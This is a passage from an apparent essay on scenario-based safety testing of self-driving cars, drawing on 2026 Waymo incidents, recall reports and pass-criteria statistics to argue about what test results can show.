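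At least one of the later incidents was different because it involved a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A closed-loop test of the planner alone would leave out the assistant, so its result would not cover this kind of failure.

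Waymo has since defended its improvements by saying that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and most schools close for part of that period. The claim would be much easier to assess if we knew how many times Waymo's vehicles had encountered stopped school buses.

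### New places and situations that nobody listed

A repair in one place may not prevent a similar failure in another. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area entries to cars that gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

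A single weakness could have affected all the cars in these seven entries, because they were running Waymo's software on the same day in the same region. Treating the entries as independent failures would therefore greatly overstate how much evidence they provide about other construction zones.

Waymo updated the software again and resumed motorway driving on 25 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight further incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars in closed lanes a few days after another update. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November. Research planners had also performed poorly in the work zones that Ghosh and colleagues reconstructed, but Waymo's planner was not among those tested, so we cannot tell from those results whether such tests would have detected these failures.

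In another incident, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected flood water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy makes the vehicle safer without making the planner more robust, and earlier test results remain relevant only to the roads and conditions where the cars still operate.

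Some situations are hard to list in advance. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered for fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Waymos blocked intersections as the crowd went home, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such incidents to the company's expansion to 15 US cities, where its cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle".

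Police can also suspend the normal rules. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes a Waymo that tried to overtake a patrol car doing this. A scenario catalogue based on traffic law and crash records could easily omit traffic breaks.

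Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, argue that developers will never catch all such cases, because new ones keep appearing. In their view, the car must recognise an unfamiliar situation, stop somewhere safe and call for help, and the person who answers must understand the scene. Engineers could test the car's part with scenarios withheld from the developers. The January school-bus incident shows why the person's understanding matters too, since the car stopped and asked the right question.

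### How scenario results enter release decisions

Liu and colleagues' assessment is meant for an independent body that decides whether a vehicle is ready for large-scale use. The examiner selects competencies that match the roads and conditions where the vehicle will operate. The 14 competencies in the Autoware test cover crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. This percentage describes crashes by human drivers, so it doesn't measure how many of a planner's possible failures the tests cover.

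A planner that collides in any run fails that competency, and failing one competency means failing the whole Behavioral Competency Test. The 14 competencies contain 783 cases, for a total of 2,349 runs. If a planner had an independent 0.1% chance of crashing in each run, it would pass the whole test only about 10% of the time. The Driving Intelligence Test gives a crash rate instead of a pass or fail, so someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

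ISO 34502, an international standard, provides a scenario-based framework for hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions but the system's intended behaviour is inadequate. Part I criticises this and related standards for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions, such as perception, at the expense of its effect on surrounding traffic. The Behavioral Competency Test is closer to existing practice, and Liu and colleagues themselves compare it to the scenario tests that companies and test organisations already use. Their larger addition is the crash rate in traffic that responds to the vehicle.

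Waymo also counts collision-avoidance tests as evidence, listing them in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* alongside its road record and reconstructions of fatal crashes. The meaning of a pass in such tests depends heavily on whether the criterion applies to each scenario or to the total. Suppose a reference driver avoids 80 of 100 collisions. A planner that avoids 75 of those 80 and ten of the other 20 avoids 85 in total, but it crashes in five scenarios where the reference driver does not. It would pass a rule based on the total but fail one that requires it to match the reference driver in every scenario. UN Regulation 157 uses the second kind of rule, with a competent and careful driver as the reference.

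California's regulators now face a similar choice about pass criteria. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to the state's freeways. If regulators wanted 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1% of the closures it meets, 299 randomly chosen closures without an error would be enough. To show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, Waymo would need about 30,000. Simulation could supply that many if the simulated closures resembled real ones, including their missing signs and gaps between cones. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which would let it compare the simulated closures with real ones.
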